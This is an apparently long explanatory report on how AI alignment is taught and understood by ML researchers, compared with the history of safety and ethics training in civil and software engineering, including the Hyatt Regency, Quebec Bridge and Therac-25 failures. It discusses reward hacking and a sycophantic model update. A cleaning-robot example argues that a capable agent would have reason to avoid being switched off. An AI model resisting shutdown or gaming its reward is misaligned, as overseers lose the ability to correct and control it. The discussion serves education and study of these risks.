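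Staff also need to know that they can raise a problem safely. Microsoft has updated its whistleblower policy to cover concerns about AI. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to Chan, OpenAI said they had violated policies on handling sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers accused the company of putting its corporate interests before safety, and feared that what it said about the firings had discouraged open disagreement. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, an outside evaluator investigating the Hugging Face break-in. He said that talking to METR was his job.

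Staff have to learn both to protect confidential information and to speak up about safety, and it can be hard to know what to do when the two conflict. A course could at least explain who may discuss what with an outside evaluator, and whom to ask when unsure.

### What the companies do not publish

The companies' descriptions of their training leave out most of what an outsider would need to judge it, including course materials, the time each course takes, test questions and pass marks. They also leave out how training for someone who designs rewards differs from training for someone who sells the finished product, although Microsoft and OpenAI both say they adapt some training to people's roles.

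They also reveal little about what new staff learn from colleagues. A researcher who joins a post-training team may hear about reward hacking on the first day, because the team has to deal with it. Someone on a team that builds products on a finished model could go much longer without hearing of it. Experienced colleagues might teach better than any onboarding course, but they could also pass on a habit of trusting the usual benchmarks.

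Incident reviews may be the most valuable teaching that outsiders can't see. OpenAI says that after significant incidents it looks for the root cause, decides on corrections and shares written lessons with the relevant internal teams. From a good review of the sycophantic GPT-4o update, for example, engineers could learn how the objective went wrong and why the company released the update anyway. How much new staff learned would depend on which teams received the review and whether they read it.

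## What machine learning researchers and students know about alignment

Outsiders can't watch most lectures or onboarding sessions, but they can ask people trained in machine learning what they know about alignment. If degree courses or employers taught them about it, they should at least recognise its basic ideas. Few surveys have tested this. Most record what AI researchers expect or fear, and someone can fear AI without knowing how an objective can go wrong.

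### A survey of familiarity

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) comes closest to a direct measurement. Field emailed about 1,090 people and got 111 responses. Most of those contacted had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Field also wrote to about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship that supported the work. Of the respondents, 66% were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% worked in AI safety. Those percentages fit a total of 86 people rather than 111, so probably only eight respondents were safety researchers.

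Respondents rated their familiarity with eight terms, from "Never heard of it" to "Know it well". For each term, the table shows the share who had never heard of it or had only heard of it.

| Term | Meaning | All | Academics |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | Making AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% | 30% |
| Scalable oversight | Checking and controlling systems as they become more capable than people | 58% | 63% |
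| Instrumental convergence | Agents with different goals tend to pursue the same subgoals | 63% | 70% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | A proposal that AI should do what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 77% | 80% |
| Machine learning algorithms | Procedures that fit a model to data | 0% | 0% |
| Logistic regression | A simple method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome | 2% | 0% |
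| Empirical risk minimisation | Choosing the model with the lowest average error on the training data | 43% | 26% |
| Markov random fields | Models of how variables depend on their neighbours | 41% | 44% |

Instrumental convergence is easiest to see with the cleaning robot. Under the improved score, which gives a point per clean square every minute, a robot in a clean room earns 1,200 points an hour. If someone switches it off for an hour, it earns none. A capable enough robot would therefore have a reason to avoid being switched off, although nobody gave it the goal of staying on. The same reasoning applies to an agent that collects coins or books hotel rooms.

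The alignment problem itself was hardly obscure, since 47% said they knew it well or fairly well. The figures were 23% for scalable oversight and 21% for instrumental convergence. (Field's abstract says that only 21% had "heard of" instrumental convergence, which makes the result sound worse than it was.)

### What the ratings miss

Field took the machine learning terms from Stanford courses and the safety terms from two reviews of the AI safety literature, so people predictably knew the machine learning terms better. The gap still suggests that the safety vocabulary had not become part of ordinary training the way logistic regression had.

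Respondents may have understood some ideas without recognising their names. Empirical risk minimisation is the formal name for something most machine learning researchers do routinely, yet 43% of respondents barely knew the term. The same may be true of instrumental convergence. While 63% were unfamiliar with the term, 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI. If the same people answered both questions, at least 14% accepted something close to the conclusion without knowing the term, though they may have got it from films rather than from an argument about subgoals.

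The list also leaves out reward hacking, specification failure and goal misgeneralisation. A respondent could have learned a lot about faulty rewards from a technical course and still have looked ignorant. An engineer could work without knowing about the proposal called coherent extrapolated volition. The result for scalable oversight is more worrying, because anyone who builds coding agents needs some way to check work that is too long or difficult to read.

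Researchers use "alignment" to mean different things. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) identifies three meanings in the machine learning literature: doing reliably what developers and users want, not making harmful social trends worse, and not pursuing goals that could lead to a takeover by AI. Instrumental convergence is relevant mainly to the third, so someone who works on the first by fine-tuning chatbots to follow instructions may never have needed the term. These aims can also conflict. Reducing a model's made-up answers is progress in the first sense, but people worried about a takeover may object to making models more competent without extra safeguards.

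The 10% response rate adds another uncertainty. Field's consent form told people that the survey would assess their familiarity with AI safety concepts, which may have put off those who had none. If people who knew at least a little about the alignment problem were twice as likely to respond as everyone else, the true share who barely knew it would be about half, not a third. If sceptics who knew the subject well were less likely to respond, the survey would instead overstate the share who barely knew it.

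### Whether unfamiliarity explains lack of concern

Respondents who knew less about safety concepts tended to be less concerned, and Field suggests that scepticism "may stem more from unfamiliarity" with the research than from disagreement with it. If so, teaching the concepts might change many sceptics' minds.

Respondents who were more familiar with instrumental convergence tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23). Differences in one account for about 5% of the variation in the other. With 111 respondents, plausible values for the correlation range from about −0.05 to −0.40.

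Among people familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off" AIs that behave badly, compared with 41% of the rest. But the familiar group was about 26 people, of whom about four agreed. It presumably included the eight safety researchers, none of whom agreed, judging by their average rating. Without them, the figure becomes four out of 18, or 22%, and most of the remaining gap would close if three people changed their answers.

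Concern about AI could also lead researchers to learn about alignment. A researcher who is already worried has a reason to read about instrumental convergence, while one who thinks the worry is silly will probably stop after the first article. Or a third factor, such as a job in a safety group, could produce both the knowledge and the concern.

In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues ran a much larger survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. This is the poll that van Erven regretted answering. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the researchers invited about 20,000 authors, offered payment and described the topic only as the future of AI progress. About 15% responded. The median respondent put the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, at 5%. The median was the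 same among respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines.

If unfamiliarity made people unconcerned, that group should have given a lower number. The check isn't perfect, because having thought about a subject differs from knowing its concepts, and people who haven't thought about a risk may pick a round number such as 5% because they have no better estimate. AI Impacts also reports that people who had thought about the risk a lot gave similar or somewhat higher estimates. That would fit a weak association like Field's, but it suggests that ignorance probably isn't the main reason researchers disagree.

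In Field's survey, 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, though 43% thought those risks were overstated. Only 17% thought safety work often slowed progress and wasted time. In an earlier survey, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a majority of machine learning researchers wanted safety research to have priority.

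### An experiment with four passages

Field also tested whether reading about AI safety changes what experts believe. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements, read one randomly assigned passage, and rated the statements again. The statements came from interviews in 2022 in which the researcher Vael Gates asked around 100 AI experts what they thought of standard arguments for existential risk. Field transcribed 42 of these interviews, used Claude to extract the objections, and turned the top nine into statements such as "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about".

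The four passages were:

- an excerpt from Stuart Russell's "Myths and Moonshine", which summarises fears about alignment
- part of Bill Joy's "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", a warning that concentrates on other technologies
- part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness", a vivid scenario set in the near future
- a WIRED article about blocking malicious uses of AI, which mentions neither superhuman AI nor extinction and served as the baseline.

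Only 87 people continued past the reading. Their answers shifted slightly towards concern, but the shift was too small to rule out chance. The passages had similar effects, though readers found Russell's the most plausible and convincing.

The experiment could only have detected a large effect, which is a simpler explanation for the small changes than Field's view that they are a sign of experts' firm, coherent worldviews. With 87 people and four passages, each group had about 22. If individual changes in a rating had a standard deviation of 0.75 points, comparing two groups would reliably detect only a difference of about 0.6 points or more on the five-point scale, which is a lot to expect from less than five minutes' reading.

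The experiment also measured agreement rather than understanding. A reader could learn from Russell how objectives go wrong and still think superhuman AI is too far away to worry about. Gates's interviews are perhaps more useful to teachers. In them, machine learning researchers preferred material written by and for their peers, with more technical content and less philosophy. That is a reason to teach alignment in technical courses, although people don't always learn most from the material they like best.

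### What researchers worry about most

Few researchers name alignment when they can name any worry. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, a University College London study, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) invited 99,516 authors of AI papers to take a survey in June and July 2024. Their reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey. The 4,260 responses they analysed amount to 4.3% of the invitations.

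One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The researchers sorted 3,718 answers by hand, giving each up to three labels.

| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Lack of human oversight in decisions | 1.9% |

O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3.4% figure as a corrective to the prominence of existential risk in public debate. Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the share was about the same in universities and industry.

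These answers are consistent with the 5% median in the other survey, since a researcher can put the chance of catastrophe at 5% and still worry most about fake news, which is already here. The question allowed only one main worry, so the 96% of researchers who named something other than alignment may still know about it. Some of the other labels probably include alignment problems. Someone who worries about biased hiring may be thinking of a model trained to copy past managers' choices, and one researcher whose answer was filed under profit-driven development complained that AI "focuses on the wrong goals".

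About half of respondents thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable. Of these, 5% named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. The latter group was more likely to name hype (10% against 2%). This suggests that many researchers associate alignment with a hypothetical future technology, as the Full Stack Deep Learning lecture did, rather than with the recommender systems and classifiers they already build.

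Survey results also depend heavily on who chooses to answer. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event gave a median risk estimate of about 50% before the event began, ten times the figure from AI authors.

Opinion may well have moved since 2024. *AI researchers urge international safeguards as industry pushes for mechanisms* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that more than 1,100 employees and executives of AI companies called for an international framework that could slow frontier development if risks outpace human oversight. The signatories are not a representative sample. But in November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey of AI researchers in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Supporting a slowdown is a much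 stronger position than wanting more safety research, but someone could hold it because of job losses or cyberattacks without being able to explain alignment problems such as reward hacking.

### Students, and where people learned what they know

*Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (Hirabayashi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to connecting people's views with their education. It received 326 responses in April 2024 and kept the 273 that passed a reading check. About 40% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The 98 students who had taken a computer science class on AI or machine learning were more likely to agree than the 175 who hadn't (p = 0.005).

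The classes may have made students more concerned, or students already interested in AI may have chosen them. Hirabayashi and colleagues did not ask what the classes covered. Students could also agree with a sentence about extinction without knowing about proxies or oversight. Still, the result counts against the idea that technical training makes people dismiss the risks. Field, by contrast, found that the most concerned respondents tended to know slightly less about machine learning, but the safety researchers in that sample may explain this.

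About 55% of the students wished that Harvard had more classes on how generative AI will affect the future. The university's first alignment course began the following year, and far more students were interested than it had places for.

Field does not report where respondents had come across the safety terms. Someone who knew "scalable oversight" could have learned it from a lecture, a colleague's paper or a podcast. O'Donovan and colleagues compared worries by gender, type of employer and attitudes to AI, but not by what people had studied. Without that information, even high familiarity with the terms would not show that courses had taught the subject.

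The academics' answers in Field's survey are poor evidence of what students learn from a course such as CS224N in 2026. These academics had a median of about five years' experience in machine learning, so roughly half had entered the field by about 2020, before chatbots trained with RLHF came into wide use. Many of them would have finished their courses before lecturers had much reason to explain reward models.

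## How safety and ethics entered civil engineering training

Courses often lag behind a field, so machine learning teaching may just need time to catch up. Russell's comparison with bridges suggests that alignment could eventually be taught in ordinary technical courses, which is where civil engineering students learn to keep structures standing.

Safety and ethics entered civil engineering training separately. The safety material is technical and includes loads, safety factors, design codes and inspection. Engineering schools taught structural calculation before any American state licensed engineers. Ethics as a professional duty developed much more slowly and mostly outside the classroom. American civil engineers had no written duty to put public safety first until 1976.

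### What a safety factor does

A safety factor is the strength of a part divided by the load its designer expects it to carry. The margin covers things the designer can't know exactly, such as the quality of the steel or the weight of the finished floor.

For example, a connection that helps hold up two walkways might have a design load of 40.7 kips (a kip is 1,000 pounds of force). About 16 kips of that is the walkways' own weight and 24 is the weight of people. With a safety factor of 1.67, the connection must hold 68 kips. If the walkways turn out 8% heavier than calculated from the drawings, the load rises by 1.3 kips and the factor falls to about 1.62, which does no harm. But if the designer has overlooked half the load, the true factor is only 0.84, and the connection will fail before it bears the load it should carry.

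These figures come from a real case, except that the connection there was much weaker.

### The Hyatt Regency walkways

On 17 July 1981, two walkways above the lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City fell during a crowded dance. *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (National Bureau of Standards, 1982) reports 113 deaths, while later accounts give 114.

The fourth-floor walkway hung directly above the second-floor one. In the original design, six steel rods ran from the ceiling through both, and each walkway rested on its own nuts. The nuts under the fourth-floor walkway held up only that walkway. The company making the steelwork had trouble with this arrangement and proposed two sets of rods, one running from the ceiling to the fourth-floor walkway and the other from there down to the second-floor walkway. With this change, the nuts under the fourth-floor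 walkway had to hold up both walkways.

Two people hanging from a rope each have to support only their own weight. If the lower person lets go of the rope and holds the upper person's ankles, the upper person's grip has to support both of them, although the load on the rope is the same.

| Fourth-floor connection | One rod, as designed | Two rods, as built |
|---|---|---|
| Design load | 20.3 kips | 40.7 kips |
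| Strength required, with a factor of 1.67 | 33.9 kips | 68 kips |
| Estimated average strength | 20.5 kips | 18.6 kips |
| Actual safety factor | 1.01 | 0.46 |

The original connection thus had almost no margin, and the change left it with less than half the strength needed for the design load. According to the National Bureau of Standards, the most heavily loaded connection was carrying about 21.4 kips when the walkways fell. People accounted for at most 2.5 kips, roughly a tenth of the load from people that the building code required the designers to allow for. The walkways' own weight accounted for the other 18.9 kips, slightly more than the connection's estimated strength of 18.2 kips. Once one connection failed, the others had no spare strength to carry its load.

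Either mistake alone would probably not have caused a collapse that evening. The investigators concluded that the original connections, though weak, could have held the people there if nobody had changed the rods. A connection that met the code for the original design could probably have held them even after the change, since its strength of 33.9 would have been well above the load of 21.4.

### What happened to the engineers' licences

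Daniel Duncan was the project engineer, and Jack Gillum supervised the work and put his professional seal on the drawings. When a technician asked about the new rods, Duncan replied that the arrangement was "basically the same as the one rod concept". The change left the loads on the rods the same but doubled the load on the fourth-floor connections.

In *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors*, the Missouri Court of Appeals (1988) described several missed chances to find the error. Duncan assured an architect, without doing the necessary calculations, that the change was sound. He also expected the steel company to design the connections, while the steel company took the drawings to mean that the engineers had already designed them. A similar misunderstanding could easily arise between a company that trains an AI model and another that builds a product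 on it, if each assumes the other has tested for reward hacking.

The engineers had a last chance to check the walkways when part of the lobby roof collapsed during construction. The owner paid them extra to check the whole atrium, and Gillum promised to personally check every connection in the hotel. The engineers reported that they had checked the walkways and found them satisfactory, but they had checked only the roof steel.

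In February 1984, the state licensing board filed a complaint against both engineers and their firm. After 27 days of hearings, a state commission found gross negligence, which it defined as "conscious indifference to a professional duty". The board voted unanimously on 22 January 1986 to revoke the two engineers' licences, according to the Los Angeles Times story *Engineers in Skywalk Collapse Appeal for Return of Licenses*. The board also revoked the firm's certificate. The engineers appealed, and a court upheld all three revocations in 1988.

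Gillum and Duncan argued that engineers customarily left such connections to steel companies, but the Missouri Court of Appeals held that custom could not override the law. It found that Gillum had accepted responsibility for the whole structural project by sealing the drawings without a disclaimer. The court also held that the board could have disciplined the engineers even if the walkways had never fallen, because their offence was neglecting to check the design. A civil lawsuit for negligence, by contrast, requires proof that the neglect caused damage.

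More teaching about loads would probably not have prevented the collapse. Adding the weight of one walkway to another is elementary, and Duncan acknowledged in his testimony that the change called for a calculation, but nobody carried it out. The case has since become teaching material, and STRUCTURE magazine calls it the "textbook cautionary tale for structural engineers". The lesson came after the disaster, even though the design broke rules that were already in the building code.

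### The Quebec Bridge and the iron ring

The Quebec Bridge fell into the St Lawrence River during construction on 29 August 1907, after steel members at the bottom of one arm buckled. *Collapse of the Quebec Bridge, 1907* reports that 75 workers were killed, while Canadian engineering bodies give the number as 76.

The Royal Commission's *Quebec Bridge Inquiry Report* (1908) blamed the bridge's collapse on errors of judgment by two engineers, Peter L. Szlapka, who designed the members, and Theodore Cooper, who approved them. They had assumed too low a figure for the bridge's own weight and never revised it, and they had allowed higher stresses in the steel than engineers had used before. The commission wrote that these errors did not come from "lack of common professional knowledge", neglect of duty or a wish to save money.

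That phrase suggests that engineers already shared a body of knowledge against which the commission could judge a design. Formal training in the subject also predated the collapse, since one of the three commissioners, John Galbraith, was dean of engineering at the University of Toronto. But according to the Royal Commission, nobody understood large steel columns well enough to design such a bridge economically, and the engineers had not carried out the special tests they needed. Engineers could have built a safe bridge, but only with considerably more metal.

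Engineers Canada's *100 years of the iron ring* puts more weight on character, attributing the collapse to flawed design and "human arrogance" because several engineers ignored or disputed workers' concerns. The two explanations call for different teaching, since knowing more about columns could prevent a mistake like Szlapka's but would not teach an engineer when to stop and listen to a worried worker. The commission's findings give some support to both. It concluded that nothing done after 27 August could have saved the bridge, but that better judgment by those in charge might have saved the workers.

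Canada's best-known response was a ceremony in which new engineering graduates make a formal commitment to high ethical standards. Herbert Haultain, a mining engineer and professor in Toronto, proposed the commitment in 1922, and the writer Rudyard Kipling supplied the text the following year. The first six engineers made the commitment in Montreal on 25 April 1925, and each received an iron ring to wear on the little finger of the working hand. According to ironring.ca's *A Brief History of the Calling of An Engineer*, Haultain wanted to prevent more disasters, but he also complained that engineers lacked a unifying spirit.

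The ceremony came almost 18 years after the collapse and has never been compulsory. The story that the first rings were made from the wreckage is a myth, according to Engineers Geoscientists Manitoba's *Iron Ring Ceremony*. Wearing the ring may well remind engineers of their responsibilities, but it doesn't help them notice that they have underestimated the weight of a bridge.

### Why American states began licensing engineers

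Wyoming passed the first American law licensing engineers in 1907. It licensed its first engineer, Charles Bellamy, on 8 August, three weeks before the Quebec Bridge collapsed, so the collapse could not have prompted the law.

Anyone in Wyoming who wanted state water for irrigation had to submit a map of the streams, canals and reservoirs involved. The state engineer, Clarence Johnston, found that lawyers, notaries and other untrained people were drawing these maps badly. *The Professional Engineering Century* (McGuirt, 2007) reports that Johnston helped write a law requiring registration, and that he later described "a most astonishing change" in the maps within a few months. This is some evidence that restricting who may do a job can improve the work quickly, though Johnston was not a neutral judge of a law he had helped write. *Catalysts for Regulation and Licensure in Engineering in the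 United States* (Luna, 2020) says the problem was with mining permits rather than water, but also attributes it to unqualified applicants.

Luna identifies only two state licensing laws that followed disasters. California created its licensing board after the St Francis Dam failed in 1928, killing at least 400 people. Texas passed its law after a gas explosion at a school in New London killed about 300 people in 1937. By then, 40 states had licensing laws of some kind. The disasters seem to have sped up the laws in California and Texas, since other states sometimes debated similar laws for more than four years.

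Engineers also wanted licensing for their own benefit. David Steinman, a bridge builder who founded the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), argued that registration laws were necessary for public safety and for "the protection of the good name of the profession". Licensing can also keep out competent competitors along with incompetent ones. The histories by McGuirt and Luna describe no role for insurers, so they don't support the idea that insurance drove the early laws.

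At first, engineers had to prove little to be licensed. NSPE's *Professional Regulation* describes early exams that someone trained in logic could pass without knowing engineering, and others that mostly tested candidates' memory of equations. Thirty states gave the first common exam in engineering fundamentals in 1965, and a national exam in professional practice became available a year later. By 1984, 77 years after Wyoming's law, all state boards were using both.

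According to NSPE, engineers seeking a licence must usually complete an accredited four-year degree, pass two exams and work for four years under a licensed engineer. This gives universities a reason to teach what the exams cover, so licensing laws now influence teaching, although disasters rarely prompted those laws.

This influence is limited because only about 28% of American engineers are licensed. Missouri's law, for example, exempted manufacturers' full-time employees when their engineering work related to their employer's own products. Engineers who train models at AI companies are in a similar position, so a machine learning licensing law modeled on the engineering laws could fail to cover most of the people who choose the models' objectives.

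### How a code about business became a code about safety

In 1877, the secretary of the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE) proposed a resolution that engineers should not keep working for an employer who overruled their judgment on serious risks to life. The board refused, saying it was "inexpedient for this Society to instruct its members as to their duties". Hoke (2007), the society's general counsel, explains that its leaders regarded conduct as a matter of personal honour and thought the resolution could insult members.

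ASCE adopted a code of ethics in 1914. According to *Depending on Character* (Pfatteicher, 2003), members accepted it reluctantly after rejecting the idea for 60 years. The Quebec Bridge had fallen seven years earlier, but none of the code's six articles mentioned the public. They required engineers to serve clients faithfully and barred them from undercutting colleagues' fees, stealing their jobs or boasting in advertisements. The society wanted engineers to have the same standing as doctors and lawyers, who both had codes.

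One article of the ASCE code could have made structures less safe. It forbade engineers to review a colleague's work for the same client without the colleague's knowledge or consent, unless the colleague had left the job. An engineer who doubted a famous designer's calculations would have had to tell the designer before checking them. ASCE dropped this rule in 1980.

The American Society of Civil Engineers added the words "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public" to its code of ethics in 1976. Hoke (2011) traces the revision to antitrust law and corruption rather than to a structural collapse. The US Department of Justice had told the society that the code's ban on price competition was illegal. While removing the ban, the society reviewed the rest of the text, and its committees noticed that the code did not mention the public. Members also wanted a stronger code after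 Vice President Spiro Agnew resigned during an investigation into kickbacks connected with an engineering contract.

The new clause changed what an engineer should do in some cases. Hoke (2014) imagines an engineer who discovers that a company is disposing of waste illegally. The company accepts her report, reminds her of her confidentiality agreement and probably intends to do nothing. The 1914 code would have let her keep quiet, but her silence could violate the later code, which puts public safety before loyalty to a client. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired had no comparable professional code to settle what they owed the company and the public.

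A broad duty is harder to enforce than a ban on cutting fees. In 1976, ASCE's conduct committee objected that the new wording was ambiguous and that the committee could not have investigated some of its existing cases under it. The board adopted the code anyway. In 2020, ASCE rewrote the code again to show which duties come first in a conflict, ranking those to society highest and those to fellow engineers lowest.

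The clause was almost five years old when the Hyatt walkways collapsed. Missouri could discipline Duncan and Gillum because state law attached specific responsibilities to an engineer's licence and seal. The case is therefore much better evidence for legal accountability than for the power of a written code.

### Accreditation

The body now called ABET began in 1932 as the Engineers' Council for Professional Development. It assessed its first engineering degree in 1936 and had accredited 580 programmes at 133 institutions by 1947. By 1932, more than half the states already licensed engineers, and structural calculation had been part of an engineer's education for decades. Accreditation came after both, and its main effect on technical content was probably to make degrees more alike.

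ABET's predecessor, an accrediting council, took a more active part in ethics. When ASCE rewrote its code of ethics in the 1970s, it started from the council's draft and decided that a shorter version would work better. The council was therefore helping to define engineers' duties as well as inspecting the courses that trained them.

For most of its history, ABET, the accrediting body, set requirements for what a programme contained, such as its curriculum, staff and facilities. By the mid-1990s, many engineers thought this was too rigid. In 1997, ABET adopted Engineering Criteria 2000, which focused on what students had learned. Instead of showing an inspector that it taught a course on steel structures, for example, a department had to show that its graduates could design something. It also had to show that they understood their professional and ethical responsibilities.

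Requiring an outcome can be stronger than requiring a number of teaching hours when departments tend to neglect a subject, because someone has to produce evidence that students learned it. But that evidence is only a proxy for how students would act as engineers. A department could collect essays in which every student correctly states that public safety comes first, and still not know whether any of them would have recalculated the load on the Hyatt connection. ABET judges computing degrees by separate criteria, so these requirements did not automatically extend to people who build software.

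### How far the comparison with bridges holds

The record supports Russell on technical content. Engineering schools taught students to keep structures standing before states required licences or a national body accredited degrees. Machine learning departments could likewise teach specification failure now, without waiting for a law or a catastrophe. People who expect no change without accreditation or licensure have a better case on ethics, because the civil engineering profession resisted written duties for decades and changed its position partly under outside pressure.

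The Hyatt case also suggests that understanding is not enough, since Duncan had the training to find the fault and still missed it. An engineer who has studied reward hacking could similarly see a high score just before a launch and decide that the new version is basically the same as the old one. Teaching helps more if someone is also required to do the check and sign the result.

The comparison is weakest on measurement. After the collapse, federal investigators built copies of the connections and loaded them until they failed, which let them estimate the strength of the most heavily loaded connection to within about 11%. Nobody can run a test that shows how much optimisation a reward model will withstand before a system finds a damaging loophole. A safety factor is strength divided by expected load, so without a measure of strength, a "safety factor" for an objective would have no clear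 meaning.

Engineers did not always have good figures either. In 1907 they knew too little about large columns, somewhat as AI developers know too little about their systems today, but they could compensate by using more steel. Machine learning has no equally dependable substitute for knowledge. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, for example, larger reward models only delayed the harm from further optimisation. Developers can limit the damage by restricting what a system may do and having people check its work, provided the checkers can recognise bad work.

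Machine learning also largely lacks an equivalent of Gillum's seal. Even the White House accord doesn't make a named engineer responsible for a model's objective at the risk of losing a licence. Such a role would be hard to create while specialists disagree about what counts as an adequate check. An examiner could still ask candidates to find the loophole in the cleaning robot's reward, since that question has a definite answer, but a correct answer would be weak evidence that they were competent to approve an AI agent for use on real websites.

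## How ethics and safety entered computing and software engineering training

Software engineering is a closer precedent for machine learning than bridge engineering is. The same university departments usually teach both software and machine learning, most developers in both work without a licence, and neither has an equivalent of the safety factor. Over the past fifty years, people who wanted programmers to learn about ethics, safety or security have tried professional codes, curriculum guidelines, licensing, accreditation and sessions inside technical courses. Accreditation and decisions by individual departments did far more than licensing.

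### Codes and curriculum guidelines

The ACM adopted a code of professional conduct in 1972. One of its five canons told members to use their skills for "the advancement of human welfare". American civil engineers had no written duty to put public safety first until 1976. The ACM could expel a member who broke the code, but programmers didn't have to be members to find work. A new code in 1992 listed 24 obligations, beginning with contributing to human well-being and avoiding harm.

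Under the 2018 version, developers should take "extraordinary care" to find and reduce the risks of machine learning systems. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, developers should keep reassessing them while the system is in use, or not release it. This would cover goal misgeneralisation. But the code doesn't explain how such failures arise, so a student could agree with all of it and still not know what to look for.

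Social and ethical topics entered the curriculum guidelines more gradually. The ACM's 1978 guidelines included a course on computers and society as an elective. In 1991, the ACM and the IEEE Computer Society recommended about 11 hours on social, ethical and professional issues for all students. This rose to 16 hours in 2001 and 18 in CS2023, more than the 12 hours that CS2023 gives to AI. However, departments can ignore the guidelines, or use the hours to teach copyright and privacy without discussing how a system might injure someone.

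### How the Therac-25 overdosed its patients

Teachers often discuss injuries using the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. Some of them died. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructed what happened from lawsuits and government records.

The machine could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. For electron treatment, magnets spread a fairly weak beam over the treatment area. For X-rays, the machine fired a beam with about 100 times the current at a target, and a filter weakened and evened out the resulting X-rays. The equipment for both treatments sat on a turntable. If the strong beam came on while the turntable was in the wrong position, the patient could receive an enormous dose.

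On an earlier model, the Therac-20, independent circuits and mechanical interlocks stopped the beam if something was out of place. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), decided not to duplicate all of these on the Therac-25 and relied more on software checks. One programmer had written the software over several years, partly reusing code from older machines. AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors on the grounds that testing had reduced them. It put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong mode at 4 × 10⁻⁹, or one in 250 million, without justifying the figure.

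The best-documented accident happened in Tyler, Texas, on 21 March 1986. Leveson, in *Medical Devices*, describes what the operator saw, and later investigation explained what the machine was doing:

1. The operator typed "x" for X-rays by mistake. The patient was supposed to receive 180 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation) from an electron beam.
2. She went back, changed the "x" to "e" and quickly pressed return through the other settings. The screen showed that the settings were verified and the beam was ready.
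3. The machine took about eight seconds to set its bending magnets, and during that time part of the program failed to register her correction. It left the beam set for X-rays, while another part moved the turntable to the electron position.
4. She switched on the beam. The machine stopped, displayed "Malfunction 54" and showed that it had delivered 6 units out of the 202 requested.
5. The machine often stopped for harmless reasons, so she pressed the key to proceed, and it fired again.

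The patient had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up to find help when the second burst hit him. The operator couldn't see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. He died five months later. Simulations suggested that he had received 16,500 to 25,000 rads, roughly 90 to 140 times the prescribed dose.

Programmers call this kind of fault a race condition, because the result depends on which of two processes finishes first. In lecture slides on the case, Feitelson traces the overdoses to race conditions in how the software read the operator's input. The operator at Tyler was experienced and so typed quickly enough to trigger the fault, which a slow typist would never have done.

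A different fault caused an overdose in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. While the operator set up a treatment, the program repeatedly added one to a stored number, and it checked the turntable's position only if that number wasn't zero. The number returned to zero after 255, so the program skipped the check on one pass in every 256. An operator who pressed a button at that moment could start the beam with the turntable in the wrong position. Repairing the fault found at Tyler did not fix this one.

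### The reports that AECL dismissed

AECL had several chances to find the problem before the Tyler accident. Leveson and Turner's timeline shows how it responded.

| Overdose | Response |
|---|---|
| Marietta, Georgia, June 1985 | Engineers told the hospital's physicist that the fault he suspected was not possible |
| Hamilton, Ontario, July 1985 | AECL blamed a small switch, changed it and told users that the machine was safer |
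| Yakima, December 1985 | AECL wrote that an overdose was impossible and that there had been no other incidents |
| Tyler, March 1986 | AECL again said an overdose was impossible and suggested an electrical problem at the hospital |
| Tyler, April 1986 | Investigation led to the software fault |
| Yakima, January 1987 | The American and Canadian authorities told users to stop routine treatment |

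After the Hamilton accident, an independent consultant recommended a separate device to measure the turntable's position. In November 1985, Canadian regulators asked for additional hardware interlocks. Either safeguard might have prevented the deaths at Tyler a few months later, even if nobody had found the software fault.

AECL's confidence also affected the machine's operators. One operator involved in an accident testified that she was taught in training that the machine had "so many safety mechanisms" that an overdose was virtually impossible. At another clinic, the machine reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days, so staff had good reason to treat warnings as a nuisance.

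### What students are meant to learn from it

Leveson and Turner think it is misleading to blame the Therac-25 accidents on a software error and stop there. The Therac-20 contained the same error that caused the Tyler deaths, but its hardware interlocks prevented injuries. They conclude that safety is a property of the whole system, not of the software alone. They expect complex software always to have another bug, so besides writing and testing it carefully, designers need protection that works even when the software is wrong.

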